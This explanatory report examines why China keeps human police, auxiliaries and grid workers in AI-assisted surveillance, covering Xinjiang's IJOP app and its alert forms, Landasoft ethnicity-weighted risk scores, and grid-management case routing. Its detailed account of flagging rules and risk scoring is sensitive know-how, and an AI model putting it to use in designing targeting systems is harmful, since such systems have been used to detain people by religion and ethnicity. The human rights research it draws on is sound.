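# Why China keeps human enforcers in its AI-assisted surveillance and policing

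## The people who act on the alerts and the systems that direct them

Police and neighbourhood authorities in China use software that combines records about residents, such as their journeys, phone contacts and appearances on camera, to single out some of them for attention. The software produces an alert, a message naming a person, vehicle or event for someone to act on. Officials speak of "pushing" alerts, and the people named in them, to a local police station or neighbourhood office. Often a police officer, contract assistant, neighbourhood worker or official from another department then visits the address, asks questions and reports back. In serious cases, the police take the person away. All those who respond are called enforcers here because they act on the alert in person.

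Fraud prevention is a recent and fairly mild example. According to 央视网's *开局起步“十五五”｜公安机关采取多种措施打击整治“利用新技术实施犯罪”* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's website, the police are building risk models that look for signs of a scam in progress, such as frequent video calls from strangers and silent calls that record the person who answers. The models generate warning instructions for local police, who then warn the likely victims and try to dissuade them from going along with the scam.

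China has been computerising its police for more than twenty years and still has millions of human enforcers. Observers give quite different explanations for this. Weighing these explanations requires knowing who the enforcers are, who directs them and which part of the work each does.

### Who does the work

The Ministry of Public Security is China's national police ministry, and public security bureaus under it run the police in each province, city and county. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, put the number of uniformed police at about 2 million in a 2024 interview with Kuo, in *‘The Sentinel State’*. The ministry's domestic security branch, which handles political cases, probably has about 100,000 agents, a figure Pei inferred from local data. China would need 8.4 million agents to match the staffing ratio of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Pei says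 the branch can be this small because the state spreads surveillance across a large number of informants and many bodies that are not security agencies, including neighbourhood committees, universities and state firms.

Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale in 2017, publishes no police numbers, according to testimony released by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). Researchers have had to reconstruct them. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP, 2023) cites an estimate of 478 police and other security staff per 100,000 people in 2017, more than twice the national figure of 212. The estimate includes assistant police but not the paramilitary People's Armed Police. It is nearly a decade old, but there is no newer estimate of the same quality.

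Auxiliary police are contract staff who assist sworn officers and have fewer legal powers. There is no reliable national count. Chinascope's *China Plans to Convert Auxiliary Police into Civil Servants* gives a figure of more than 1.2 million at the end of 2024, or 46 percent of frontline police personnel. It attributes the figure to the ministry but took it from the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Communist Party. Academic estimates from around 2015 ranged from two to four million. The 1.2 million figure implies about 1.4 million sworn officers on the front line, which is plausible for a force of 2 million.

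The duties of auxiliaries are clearer than their numbers. Bernama's *China Records 12.8 Pct Drop In Criminal Cases* (2026) relays the ministry's count of 210 police officers and 142 auxiliaries who died on duty in 2025, which shows that many auxiliaries do dangerous work. In Pingbian, a rural county in Yunnan, the police bureau stations full-time auxiliaries in villages. 云南日报's *屏边县——健全辅警全链条制度体系* (2026) describes them patrolling, looking for hazards, gathering information and helping to settle family quarrels. They also work within the county's grid system.

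That system, grid management, divides towns and villages into units of a few hundred households, each with assigned workers who report on residents and incidents and handle problems. The usual national figure of 4.5 million grid workers comes from state media during the Covid-19 pandemic, as cited in a *New York Times* article that Deccan Herald republished as *In China, Covid-era controls may outlast the virus*. *Serving the People by Controlling Them* (Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey, 2025) still used it three years later. The figure now looks either out of date or loosely defined. In July 2026, *党建引领基层高效能治理一线调研丨一张“网”，如何兜住千家事* (冯, 赵 and 石, 2026) reported 873,000 grid workers in 341,000 grids in Henan alone. That would be almost a fifth of the old national total, in a province with about 7 percent of China's people.

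Some of that may be growth, but much of it is probably labelling, so the national figure is best read as the number of people who hold the title of grid worker. In Sanmenxia, the Henan city that 冯 and colleagues visited, the official count includes both full-time and part-time workers. Since 2025 the city has signed up delivery riders and couriers as part-time grid workers because they already pass through every street. Pei described the same practice in *Grid Management* in 2021. In Dazhou, in Sichuan province, only 3 percent of grid workers were paid and full-time, and many local governments had given a new title to people already on the neighbourhood committee's payroll.

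Enforcers' pay also varies widely. China Change's *China’s Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023) puts a police officer's pay at 180,000 to 200,000 yuan a year. Most places pay grid workers 2,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, according to Grünberg and colleagues. One officer therefore costs about as much as four to eight grid workers, which matters for any argument that machines would be cheaper than people.

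Officials who make home visits are the hardest group to count. In Xinjiang, superiors sent party and government staff to households to question residents and record their answers. Because the staff did this in addition to their regular jobs, headcounts of police and grid workers do not include them.

### Who directs them

Police officers answer to their bureau, and grid workers answer to a neighbourhood or township office. The political-legal commission, the Communist Party committee that directs police, prosecutors and courts at each level of government, sits above both. The central commission discloses very little, so *The CCP's Domestic Security Taskmaster* (Pei, 2021) pieces together its work from the websites and yearbooks of its local counterparts.

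A typical county commission in the late 2010s had about twenty authorised posts, and some of its offices had only one or two people. With so few staff, a commission cannot run surveillance itself, so it assigns tasks to the agencies that do. It also vets police and court officials for political loyalty, oversees the building of the grid system and some camera networks, and coordinates stability maintenance, the official term for preventing protest, unrest and organised opposition. The sector under the commissions employed close to 2.7 million people in 2021, including judges, prosecutors and prison staff as well as police.

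Responsibility for the cameras is also divided. Pei told Kuo that the police ministry operates Skynet, an urban network that only the police can use. Local political-legal commissions are responsible for Sharp Eyes, which dates from 2016 and covers much of the countryside. Local governments, businesses and housing estates built and paid for many of its parts. Since 2023 a newer body, the party's Society Work Department, has supervised the general direction of grassroots governance and passed information about local tensions upwards. Grünberg and colleagues expect its duties to overlap with those of older bodies. An alert may therefore reach an enforcer through the police or through the neighbourhood administration, and the two channels come together in a party committee that has a very small office.

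### From Golden Shield to smart policing

In the 1980s and 1990s each branch of the Chinese police kept its own information. Criminal investigators, the economic crime branch and counter-terrorism officers ran separate intelligence offices, rarely shared what they had, and threw away or withheld what they could not use themselves. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes how the ministry tried to end this with the Golden Shield project, a national network linking police databases and surveillance equipment. The project took shape from about 2000, and Schwarck dates its launch to 2003. A year after the launch, police chiefs from across the country agreed on a plan for a single "public security intelligence system" that would use the network.

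In 2008, Chinese police leaders adopted intelligence-led policing, a method British forces developed in the 1990s, as their blueprint. It puts analysis ahead of patrol and investigation. Officers send in what they learn, analysts combine it into an assessment, and commanders use the assessment to decide where to send officers, who then report back. Bureaus from the ministry down to the counties opened intelligence departments, and one Chinese author counted 28,000 analysts nationwide in 2015. Police work that used to start with a complaint or a crime could now start with an assessment from one of these departments. Schwarck thinks the method appealed to a police force that was short of people because it promised to do more with the same number. On that reading, police leaders wanted to direct officers better and had no plan to replace them.

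In 2017, the ministry began promoting "smart policing", which aimed to put large-scale data analysis directly into officers' hands. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) summarises a handbook on the subject that Tsinghua University published in 2018. The handbook explains how to merge scattered databases and reduce each person to a single identifying code so that searches run faster. Its screenshots of a system in Hunan province show hotel check-ins, train and air journeys, call records and a warning when a "high risk" individual arrives in an officer's area. Officers needed a login and the right permissions, but no court order. The main weakness was the input data, because provincial databases were incompatible and many officers had no training in entering data properly.

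Artificial intelligence entered official plans at about the same time. In 2017 the outgoing security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the party's top leadership on using it to predict threats to social order, and officials now call building AI into security work "intelligentization". The ministry's current five-year plan dates from June 2026. 法治日报's *公安部编制印发《公安发展“十五五”规划》* (2026), a summary in the official legal newspaper, lists "smart public security" and a police force loyal to the party among the plan's measures, and stresses the leading role of technology. *我国社会稳定形势持续向好* (李 and 孙, 2026) mentions the defence of political security first among the plan's seven goals. Neither article mentions replacing officers with machines, though a press summary would be an unlikely place to announce it.

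### Four jobs and four explanations

People do four jobs in a system like this. They collect data, as when a grid worker registers a new tenant. They verify alerts by checking the flagged person and reporting whether further action is needed. They decide on a measure, which may be a warning, regular visits, detention or nothing at all. And they physically carry out the measure, by standing at the door or putting the person in a car. A single enforcer may do two or three of these jobs in one afternoon, which is partly why discussions of Chinese surveillance tend to treat them as one.

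An automated process has a "human in the loop" when a person must act or give approval before the system's output takes effect. A grid worker who only enters data is not in the loop in this sense, because that work ends before there is any output. The officer who verifies the alert and the superior who decides what to do about it are both in the loop. The officer who makes the arrest is also in the loop, strictly speaking, even if he has no say in whether to make it. A person can therefore be in the loop without ever refusing to act or approve.

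The debate includes four explanations for why people still hold these positions. The first is that machines cannot yet do the work. The second is that if a person acts on every alert, that person can be blamed for mistakes instead of the system and the officials behind it. The third is that visits and reports test loyalty by showing superiors which subordinates obey. The fourth is that the leadership deliberately keeps people in place as a check because it does not want coercion to run on software alone.

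China may keep human enforcers for different reasons in different jobs, so an explanation can be right about one job and wrong about another. Cameras and phone records can do much of the collecting, but arrests still need people. Technical limits might therefore explain why China keeps the officer who makes the arrest, but not the official who signs the order. Blame falls most naturally on whoever verified or decided. To act as a check on the software, a person needs the power to stop a measure, which an auxiliary ordered to fetch a suspect does not have. Loyalty is harder to tie to one job, because a superior can watch for obedience in any of the four, including data entry.

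### What the evidence can show

Leaked files give the closest view of daily enforcement. They contain orders, lists of names and sometimes counts of people checked and detained, and they were written for colleagues, not the public. Most of the important ones come from Xinjiang and date from 2017 to 2019. A file from one county in one month cannot establish what other counties did or what any county does now.

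Procurement notices are more plentiful. An agency that wants to buy a system has to describe it to bidders, so the notices show which functions officials wanted, when, and at what price. They do not show whether the supplier delivered or whether anyone used the result. Job advertisements have similar strengths and gaps. Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang’s Rapidly Evolving Security State* uses them to trace the recruitment of nearly 90,000 police in a region that publishes no totals, but not every advertised post is filled.

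The code of an app that enforcers carry shows which fields they must fill in and which answers they can choose, including whether they can record that an alert was mistaken, but not how often they do so.

Researchers have to ask enforcers what they think they are doing. Guo (2024) did fieldwork in Shaanxi province in 2023 for *Under Watchful Eyes* and learned from interviews that many neighbourhoods score their surveillance staff each month on a ten-point scale. Staff lose one point for skipping a visit to a person on the watch list and two to five for failing to keep complaints from turning into collective action. Guo also found, in a statistical analysis, that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more such workers, while more cameras made no difference. The result is suggestive, but local governments decide where to post workers and may do so for reasons that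 also affect unrest. People who agree to talk to a researcher are also an unusual group, and Guo's survey data included too few respondents from minority regions such as Xinjiang to support many conclusions about them.

Official statements cover the whole country and are often the only source for recent years. They are reliable about what the leadership wants officials to aim for, but much less reliable about what happens in practice. Pei suspects that provinces published their impressive grid headcounts mainly to show Beijing that they had formally complied with its policy. Official statements are even less reliable about motives, since a ministry that kept junior staff to take the blame would be unlikely to say so.

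## How Xinjiang's platform turns data into a police visit

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the Xinjiang police system that combines data on residents, flags some as suspicious and sends tasks to officials. The region's police began posting procurement notices for it in August 2016, the month Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's party secretary. The supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. In February 2018, Human Rights Watch's *China* gave the first public account of the platform, based on the notices, official reports and interviews. Four internal government bulletins that leaked later confirmed that account, according to *How China Targets Uighurs One by One for Using a Mobile App*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Almost all the detailed evidence about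 how the platform worked comes from 2016 to 2019.

### Taking the app apart

Enforcers communicated with the platform through a phone app. Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, found a copy in early 2018 that anyone could download. To check that it was real, she compared its digital certificate, which works as the developer's signature, with the one on another app from the same developer on a Chinese government website. The two matched, she explains in Human Rights Watch's *China’s ‘Big Brother’ App* (2019). CETC owned the developer at the time.

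The copy was a version from 20 November 2017. Human Rights Watch hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018) describes ten days of work, in which the team turned the app back into readable code, altered it so they could open each screen separately, and listed the data that each form would send to the police. The team worked through the app with Wang, because Cure53 could not read Chinese and Wang could not read code. Human Rights Watch published the results in May 2019 in *China’s Algorithms of Repression*.

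The researchers had no username or password and never connected to the police servers, so they saw only empty forms, with no real alerts or completed reports. They had to work out some screens from the code alone. They also did not see the central system that chose whom to flag, which Human Rights Watch calls "largely a black box".

Code that doesn't work can also mislead researchers. The first edition of the study reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. After Megvii objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code in the app did not work.

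### What went in

Machines supplied much of the data. Cameras monitored streets, shops, schools and the homes of religious figures, and some had facial recognition or night vision. Wi-Fi sniffers recorded the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints and the gates of housing estates sent in identity card numbers and number plates. Some checkpoints had "data doors", which secretly recorded the identifiers of people's phones as they walked through. From July 2016, drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol while a camera read the number plate. The app also displayed electricity readings and drew on details of parcel deliveries, though Human Rights Watch could not establish how these reached the platform.

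Officials collected much of the rest of the data on home visits. Starting in 2014, the authorities sent out 200,000 of them, including employees of state firms. They could visit a family they considered untrustworthy as often as every day, while they might visit others once every two months. The app had fields for them to fill in about each resident, including height, blood type, religion and political affiliation. Residents do not seem to have been able to refuse.

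Collecting data, the first of the four jobs, required judgement even though it looks like clerical work. The app listed 36 "person types" for special attention, which Human Rights Watch translated in full. Some are matters of record, such as having returned from abroad, but others depend on the visiting official's impression. One type covered people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", and another covered people who avoided their neighbours, seldom used the front door and acted suspiciously. Officials also had to report anything else that seemed "unusual". One interviewee said that this included owning a lot of books, unless there was a ready explanation, such as being a teacher. The official's opinion was recorded as data, and an officer who later received it in an alert could easily have mistaken it for something a machine had detected.

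Police also collected data by searching phones. The Xinjiang Documentation Project studied more than 400,000 police reports from Urumqi, the regional capital, dated April 2017 to April 2019, from a police database that The Intercept (2021) had obtained. It found that police mainly used spot checks of identity cards and phones to decide who was untrustworthy. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) used the same leak to examine a police list of forbidden files. It found more than 1,000 different files from the list on the phones of about 1,400 residents, and 57 percent of these files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings of the Quran. According to the police reports, some people switched to basic phones or left their phones at home, but giving up a smartphone was also one of the 36 types in the app.

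### The rule and the alert

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appeared to work through simple "if a, then b" rules. If the person buying petrol was not the registered owner of the car, the system sent someone to find out why. Similar rules covered a phone that disappeared from the network, a person who stayed abroad "too long" and a resident who left the area where they were registered to live. Some rules extended to relatives, so a person could receive a visit because a family member had opened a new phone account.

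The evidence for this simplicity comes from what officers receive on their phones, where an alert about unusual electricity use would look the same whether a fixed threshold or a statistical model had triggered it. Researchers from CETC and the Xinjiang police had published a paper on judging risk from patterns of electricity use, so the central system may have been running more elaborate analysis. Human Rights Watch could not tell to what extent it was. In 2019, Wang judged the system intrusive but "crude and labor-intensive".

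Gaps in the data created some of that labour. When an identity card stopped leaving traces, the platform sent an officer to find out why, and the officer chose from eleven answers. Two of these were that the person was in criminal detention or in political education, so the platform could send an officer to look for someone the authorities had already locked up. Another was that the person had left Xinjiang, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign that the platform might not be connected to police systems in other provinces.

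A rule of this kind can flag someone without anyone doing any of the four human jobs. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group's paper, describes the authorities' tools as flagging people "often without any human decision-maker involved". That description fits how the app flagged people but not what followed, because most alerts in the 2017 version opened a task for a person.

### One electricity alert, from mission to form

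The app labeled such a task an "investigative mission". The central system sent it straight to an officer, with the person's name, address, identity number and phone number, a description of the problem and sometimes an instruction. In a sample mission left in the code, the officer is to check whether a man still lives in Urumqi and look into his family situation. According to official reports from the period, officials were supposed to act the same day on what the platform sent them.

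Suppose a household used more electricity than the system treated as normal. The alert gave the dates of the unusual use and the meter reading. The officer went to ask about it and then chose a reason from a menu:

- the household had bought new electrical goods;
- it was renovating;
- the person was a farmer;
- the person had cutting or welding tools, or other equipment with no reasonable domestic use;
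- there was no explanation, which made the person suspicious;
- other.

The officer then had to say whether the case needed an "in-depth investigation" by the police and, if so, why. Cure53 adds that if the alert was a false positive, the officer could enter the true meter reading.

This step covers the second job, verification, and the first part of the third, deciding on a measure. The form gave the officer considerable discretion. Three of the six reasons were innocent, and the officer had to justify asking for an investigation but not closing the case. An officer who accepted that the family had bought a heater could apparently close the case.

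A police researcher described the same arrangement in October 2016, when discussing a data platform in Jiashi, a county in Kashgar prefecture. If a person who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, the police would send an officer to check how the person was using it. If nothing was wrong, the officer would record that and lower the alert level. Human Rights Watch, which quotes him from a press article, notes that the article did not name the platform, so it may not have been IJOP. But his account shows that at least some designers of these systems expected officers to clear a share of the alerts.

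The app also put pressure on officers not to clear suspects. It attached the officer's identity and location to each report, so anyone who cleared a suspect did so under their own name, and supervisors used the app to score their subordinates. The menu let an officer explain why a family had used more electricity, but not record that electricity use was a poor reason to visit them.

Other forms gave the officer less freedom. When a checkpoint flagged a second-hand car or one belonging to a person on a watch list, the officer had to search it and decide whether it needed a second check. The officer had to give a reason for *not* checking again, for example that the driver had borrowed the car from a relative or that it belonged to an employer. Leniency therefore took more work than suspicion, the reverse of the electricity form. The officer still made the choice on both forms, but a tired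 official with many alerts to clear by nightfall might well have treated them differently.

The questions could also catch people out, because the police already knew some of the answers. A young woman Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said an official phoned her mother in Xinjiang and asked how many years she had had her phone number. When her mother said eleven, the official told her she was lying and that it was seven. Her mother was frightened and accidentally cut off the call. She later bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days after that, the authorities detained them both for buying the card and using it to call Aylin abroad. Human Rights Watch suggests that the app's data fields may explain such calls.

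The steps after an officer asked for an in-depth investigation are much less clear, because they took place outside the app. Official reports say the authorities weighed IJOP data alongside other information, such as a person's behavior at political study meetings. Two visiting teams wrote that anyone "who ought to be taken, should be taken" into custody. The final decision on detention therefore seems to have belonged to someone other than the visiting officer, and the instructions encouraged that person to detain. The officer could keep a case from going further, but there is no sign in the app that the officer could call back a case already sent on for investigation.

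### When the alert named the measure

At checkpoints, by contrast, the system alerted the officer when it recognised a person from an identity card, a face or a phone. The alert gave the time and place of the match and the action to take. The code contains three actions: collect information from the person, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

Human Rights Watch asked Cure53 whether officers or headquarters chose between these. Cure53 found signs that headquarters set the value, but thought that officers might be able to edit it. It marked the finding as "assumed", the grade it used when it had indications but lacked the wider context. It is also impossible to tell from the code whether "headquarters" meant a commander who had read the file or a rule that set the order according to the person's category. If it was a rule, software did the third job and the officer did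 only the fourth, carrying out the measure.

In the code that Cure53 quotes, when the app shows the panel for an immediate arrest, it checks whether the officer has ticked a box. If the box is empty, the app produces a message to select "arrested". Cure53 does not show what happens next, but checks like this normally prevent a user from submitting a form until they have ticked the box. If this one did, the officer had no way to report that they had considered the order and let the person go.

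The same form also sends a yes-or-no value called "isMatch", which probably let the officer report that the person at the checkpoint was not the person in the alert. If so, an officer could correct a misidentification but not an unjustified decision to arrest someone.

People who had been through checkpoints told Human Rights Watch in 2018 about milder outcomes. A man it calls Alim could go anywhere for a week after his release from several weeks in police detention. Then he walked into a shopping mall, an orange alarm went off, and police escorted him to the station. He told them he had been released because he was innocent. An officer replied that "they" updated the list every day and suggested that he stay at home. The officers let him leave, but apparently had no control over the list. Another former detainee said that checkpoint officers called the police station in his home area to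 ask why the machine had flagged his family. The station explained that the family was on a blacklist because of his detention and his foreign nationality. Their cards kept setting off the machines after the call.

### Risk scores in the Landasoft files

In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation based partly on a leak from Landasoft, a Chinese company that sold software to the Xinjiang police. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) describes the leaked material as more than 20,000 internal emails and a large database. Freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained the material through an intermediary. Reporters checked it by looking up phone numbers and comparing details with public records.

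Landasoft had once resold i2, an IBM program that police use to find connections between people, and then built its own similar product. It signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in the autumn of 2015. Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* that Landasoft's software powered IJOP, but the procurement notices found by Human Rights Watch list the CETC subsidiary as the supplier. These accounts could both be true if Landasoft's program ran inside a platform that CETC had assembled, but it is not clear how the products fitted together, or whether the app's missions and the leaked scores came from the same program.

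Kang reconstructs the process from the files and from interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers. The software merged police data into a dossier on each person and added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, worked out risk scores and decided whom to detain. They recorded each person as high, medium or low risk, often using a score out of 100 from which they deducted points for traits such as having grown a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

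Like the "if a, then b" rules in the app, a scale like this needs no artificial intelligence, and a clerk could work it out on paper. But the scale adds traits together, so several weak grounds for suspicion could put a person in the high-risk group even if none of them alone would have justified a visit.

On this account people did all four jobs, including the decision to detain. But several of the people interviewed described decisions that involved little judgment. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, said that officers were told that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct". Six former officers and administrators said that officials issued arrest quotas, which would have increased detentions regardless of what enforcers found when they visited. Landasoft's emails show engineers hurrying to fix a software bug so that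 hundreds of people whom the system had classed as high-risk could go free. If correcting the classification was enough to free them, the officials with the power to release them cannot have been examining individual cases closely.

One of the six, Kalbinur Sidik, was a teacher whom the authorities assigned to collect information on the residents of her building. At a government office in Urumqi, she watched a young official use a Landasoft program that listed people with tags such as "goes out at night" and "unemployed". The official clicked a button marked "Push Alert", and names filled the screen. She told Sidik that the police would detain and interrogate these people. A person set off this alert and, unlike with the electricity form, no one seems to have planned a visit to check whether the suspicion was sound. This is one woman's memory of a single afternoon, but it fits what others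 said about quotas, and it suggests that the careful sequence in the app may not have been how people were usually sent to camps.

### What is known about the platform now

Very little is known about how the police used IJOP in 2025 and 2026. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, mentions the platform in the present tense, but only in one sentence of background. Its evidence is about data centres, which Kondi traced by searching about 420,000 project records from the region. Campaign for Uyghurs also writes as though the platform is running. Neither source includes an alert, a form or a count of people flagged in those years.

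The Associated Press interviews do not fill the gap, because their information about the platform dates mainly from the crackdown. The Xinjiang government told Kang in 2025 that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and does not target any ethnic group. The statement, as the agency quoted it, does not mention IJOP.

Institutions in Xinjiang have continued to buy systems that produce alerts. In October 2024, a vocational school in Yanqi county, run by a paramilitary organisation that governs parts of the region, signed a 796,900 yuan contract for a "smart campus". Kondi found that it included 15 face-recognition terminals, each able to store 50,000 faces. When a student breaks a curfew or enters a restricted area, the system sends an alert with a photograph and the student's details. Kondi warns against drawing wider conclusions from single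 cases, and she reports no link between this system and IJOP.

If the police still use the 2017 app, they have probably had to rewrite parts of it. The app let officials record data in five settings, one of which was "in political education camps", and Kondi writes that the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and shifted towards forced labour. The platform or a successor is probably still in use, since the police had spent years building files on almost everyone in the region and had little reason to give them up. But the published evidence doesn't show whether an officer can still close a case because a family has bought a heater.

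## How city grid management sends alerts to neighbourhood workers

Elsewhere in China, the software that sends someone to a resident's door is often part of the grid system. Many of its tasks are harmless, such as dealing with a fallen tree or a car blocking a fire lane. But grid workers also register tenants, visit recently released prisoners and report quarrels that could grow into protests. They supply much of the system's data and carry out many of the tasks it generates.

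### From one Beijing district to the whole country

Dongcheng, a district in central Beijing, began the first trial of grid management in 2004. The word "grid" comes from computing. The system was meant to give each problem, such as a broken railing or a family dispute, a location and somebody responsible for it. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, counts 589 grids in Dongcheng, each with seven assigned people, including a police officer, a firefighter, a judicial worker and a party branch secretary. Trivial conflicts were supposed to stay within the grid, and even complicated ones were supposed to go no higher than the street office, the lowest tier of city government.

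Zhoushan, a city in Zhejiang province, introduced a different model in 2007, in which each grid had 100 to 150 families and a "service team". Local governments elsewhere did not know which model to copy, because national leaders kept changing the emphasis. Zhou Yongkang, then the security chief, endorsed Beijing's version in 2010, but Xi Jinping stressed services a year later. In 2015 the leadership made grids part of a public security network that was to cover all key districts by 2020. The official wording included services again only after that.

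Some cities treated grid management mainly as street upkeep. Shanghai's 2013 rules define the work as inspecting "objects", such as manhole covers and fire hydrants, and "events", such as unlicensed stalls and illegal building. The definition does not mention watching residents. Inspectors report problems through an information system, departments fix them, and the city checks the results.

Grid sizes still vary. Jiangsu province reported 120,000 grids in 2020, averaging 670 people each, while a grid in Shenzhen covers 300 to 500 flats, or about 1,000 people. Zhengzhou's grid regulation, in force since June 2026, divides grids into urban grids, rural grids and "dedicated" grids for other specific places. The regulation's term for the approach is "party building + grid + big data".

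### Service and surveillance in the same visit

Mittelstaedt argues that grids extend the existing bureaucracy, despite their reputation as a new form of government. When local officials received conflicting instructions, they copied what they knew. Family planning offices created family planning grids, police created police grids, and each passed its own tasks down. This created a layer of workers who manage residents for the offices above them and have little reason to let residents settle matters themselves.

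His evidence comes from speeches, local rules, scoring sheets and 88 job notices from 2019 and 2020. Of the notices, 57 set political requirements and 45 specified where applicants had to have their household registration, which usually favoured locals. Locals know more about their neighbours and find it easier to talk to them. In Jianyang, a city in Sichuan, the official list gave a full-time grid worker 135 tasks and had no separate heading for service. Spotting and reporting "hidden dangers" accounted for 83 of the tasks and collecting basic information for another 25, together four-fifths of the list.

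The scoring sheets mostly emphasise information work. One township in Shanxi gave 80 of 100 points for information and statistics and 10 for residents' opinion of the worker. But a township in Sichuan gave 40 points for residents' awareness and satisfaction. The lists and scoring sheets also show only what superiors wanted. The wording of official duties has changed since 2021. Puyang, a city in Henan, now includes services to residents among the eight duties in its grid regulation, along with collecting information, gathering public opinion and looking for disputes.

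It is often impossible to tell whether a visit is service or surveillance. Mittelstaedt describes an elderly man in Nanjing, Mr Ji, who told his grid worker that his mentally ill son might hurt other residents and that the family could barely pay for treatment. The grid worker checked the story and brought in neighbourhood leaders and colleagues from the political-legal side, and together they found a hospital that would treat the son fairly cheaply. The family got the help it had asked for, and the authorities learned about a man they would probably have classed as a risk.

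Information collected during a visit can also be used later for another purpose. In February 2020 court staff in Beiliu, in Guangxi, joined the local Covid-19 campaign and realised that grid workers' records could help them find people they had been unable to trace. They filled in missing addresses and phone numbers and delivered 31 court summonses in person. A resident who gave a phone number for epidemic control could not have known that a court would use it.

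### Knocking on doors in Shenzhen

Shenzhen shows why a city with plenty of technology still hired thousands of people to collect data. In 2019, only 4.9 million of its roughly 22 million inhabitants had full local household registration. The city had launched the Weaving the Net programme in 2013, partly to keep track of residents without it by where they lived. The programme gave every building an identification number and used grid workers to find out who was inside.

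Zhao and Douglas-Jones (2022) studied these workers, whom they call data workers, in *Weaving the Net*. The pandemic prevented on-site research, so they used policy papers, job advertisements, technology companies' publicity and workers' posts on public forums. The posts are anonymous, and unhappy workers may be more likely to write them, so the posts are better evidence of what the job involves than of how the average worker feels about it.

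One worker described starting the day with a team meeting, then walking the grid with a work phone, knocking on doors and asking questions. The worker's uniform was "90% like police uniforms" apart from the badge. The app had buttons for checking the population, city facilities, companies and incidents. Another worker wrote that hardly anyone reported voluntarily and that a supervisor checked the records every month. Missing three or more people meant a fine of 300 yuan.

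The city had 18,000 grids and 16,000 workers in 2020, so some workers covered more than one grid or some grids had no worker. Outsourcing companies employed the workers on contracts of one to three years and paid them 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a month after tax, about half the city's average salary. Their work resembled a junior civil servant's, but they could not be promoted into the civil service.

Zhao and Douglas-Jones conclude that the "smart city" depended on a great deal of manual work, because cameras and sensors could not easily collect the information it needed about tenants and leases. An electronic identity app from the firm EiDlink used facial recognition and the city's registration database, but the firm's marketing video still showed a uniformed grid worker coming to the door to check who was there. This gives some support to the technical explanation of why people remain, at least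 for data collection around 2020. That support is weaker than it looks, though, since a company selling to a government with 16,000 grid workers would naturally design a product for them to carry.

### From report to closure

Puyang's regulation, in force since January 2025, sets out how a report in the system reaches someone who can deal with it. *清单制厘清网格权责* (马意翀, 2026), an article in the state news magazine *Liaowang*, describes the process and its deadlines.

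A grid worker who finds a problem uploads a photo of it through an app. The neighbourhood office decides whether it can handle the matter itself. If not, the case goes to the township or street office, or to a district platform, which identifies the responsible department. For complicated cases, the head of the township or street party committee must approve the request for help, which officials call "blowing the whistle", and assign it to one of four classes, from routine to emergency. The grid management office must send out the task within ten minutes to two hours. The department then has four hours to accept it and, for ordinary matters, five working days to finish. The platform records how long each step takes, and a follow-up after the case closes checks whether the result was satisfactory.

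马 describes a tree that the wind blew across the Majia River, where it trapped rubbish. The water department and the city management department shared responsibility for the site. Under the old procedure, the grid worker had to write to the street office, which then wrote to the departments, and this took a long time. Now a photograph goes to the district platform, which assigns the job using the regulation and each department's official list of duties.

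In mid-April 2025, the leader of a "micro-grid", a smaller unit within a grid, noticed that residents on Mianfang East Road in Zhengzhou were parking in a fire lane and reported it, according to *九维协同 全域智治* (Zhengzhou Evening News, 2025). The neighbourhood's party secretary then took a team to see nearby institutions, including the city's employment service centre, whose car park stood empty at night. They set up a meeting of residents, officials and institutions to discuss sharing it. Seventy-two hours later, there were 13 shared parking spaces, free at night, with an automatic barrier and new road markings.

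Software played a small part in this by carrying the report, but it could not have persuaded the employment centre to open its car park. The newspaper does not mention a fine or a visit from the police. It presented the case as a success in a series promoting the city's grid system, so the speed is probably not typical.

Cameras can also start a case. In Yingzhou, a district of Fuyang in Anhui province, they detect street vendors and others who occupy the road without permission. An automatic loudspeaker message first asks them to move, and the system assigns the case to a nearby urban management officer only if they stay, according to People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026).

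Workers seem to keep some control over their day. In August 2026, 人民网's *行进中国｜“AI镇长”不下班* followed Weng Jiaming, a village grid worker in Changzhou, Jiangsu, who opens his town's app at eight in the morning to check his tasks from the "AI town head". He looked through the list and decided to inspect businesses first.

Residents have more of a role in the grid process than they had with the Xinjiang app of 2017, whose alerts were usually about the residents themselves. A resident can start a grid case, and in Puyang somebody checks afterwards whether the problem has gone away. The difference is smaller when a grid worker's report concerns a person, because a follow-up call to the neighbour who complained does not help the person complained about.

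### What AI has added

Clerks used to read each report and decide which office should handle it, and this step has changed most clearly in 2025 and 2026. In Xinyang, another city in Henan, a large AI model now reads the photographs and text that grid workers upload and identifies the type of event. An algorithm then picks the responsible unit, and simple cases go automatically to city management, the police or another department. 卢 and 李 (2026), in *为每个网格配一个不下班的管家（AI在河南）*, describe this as a working system, part of a platform the city built at the start of 2026 by connecting 27 information systems. Puyang's platform also assigns tasks automatically.

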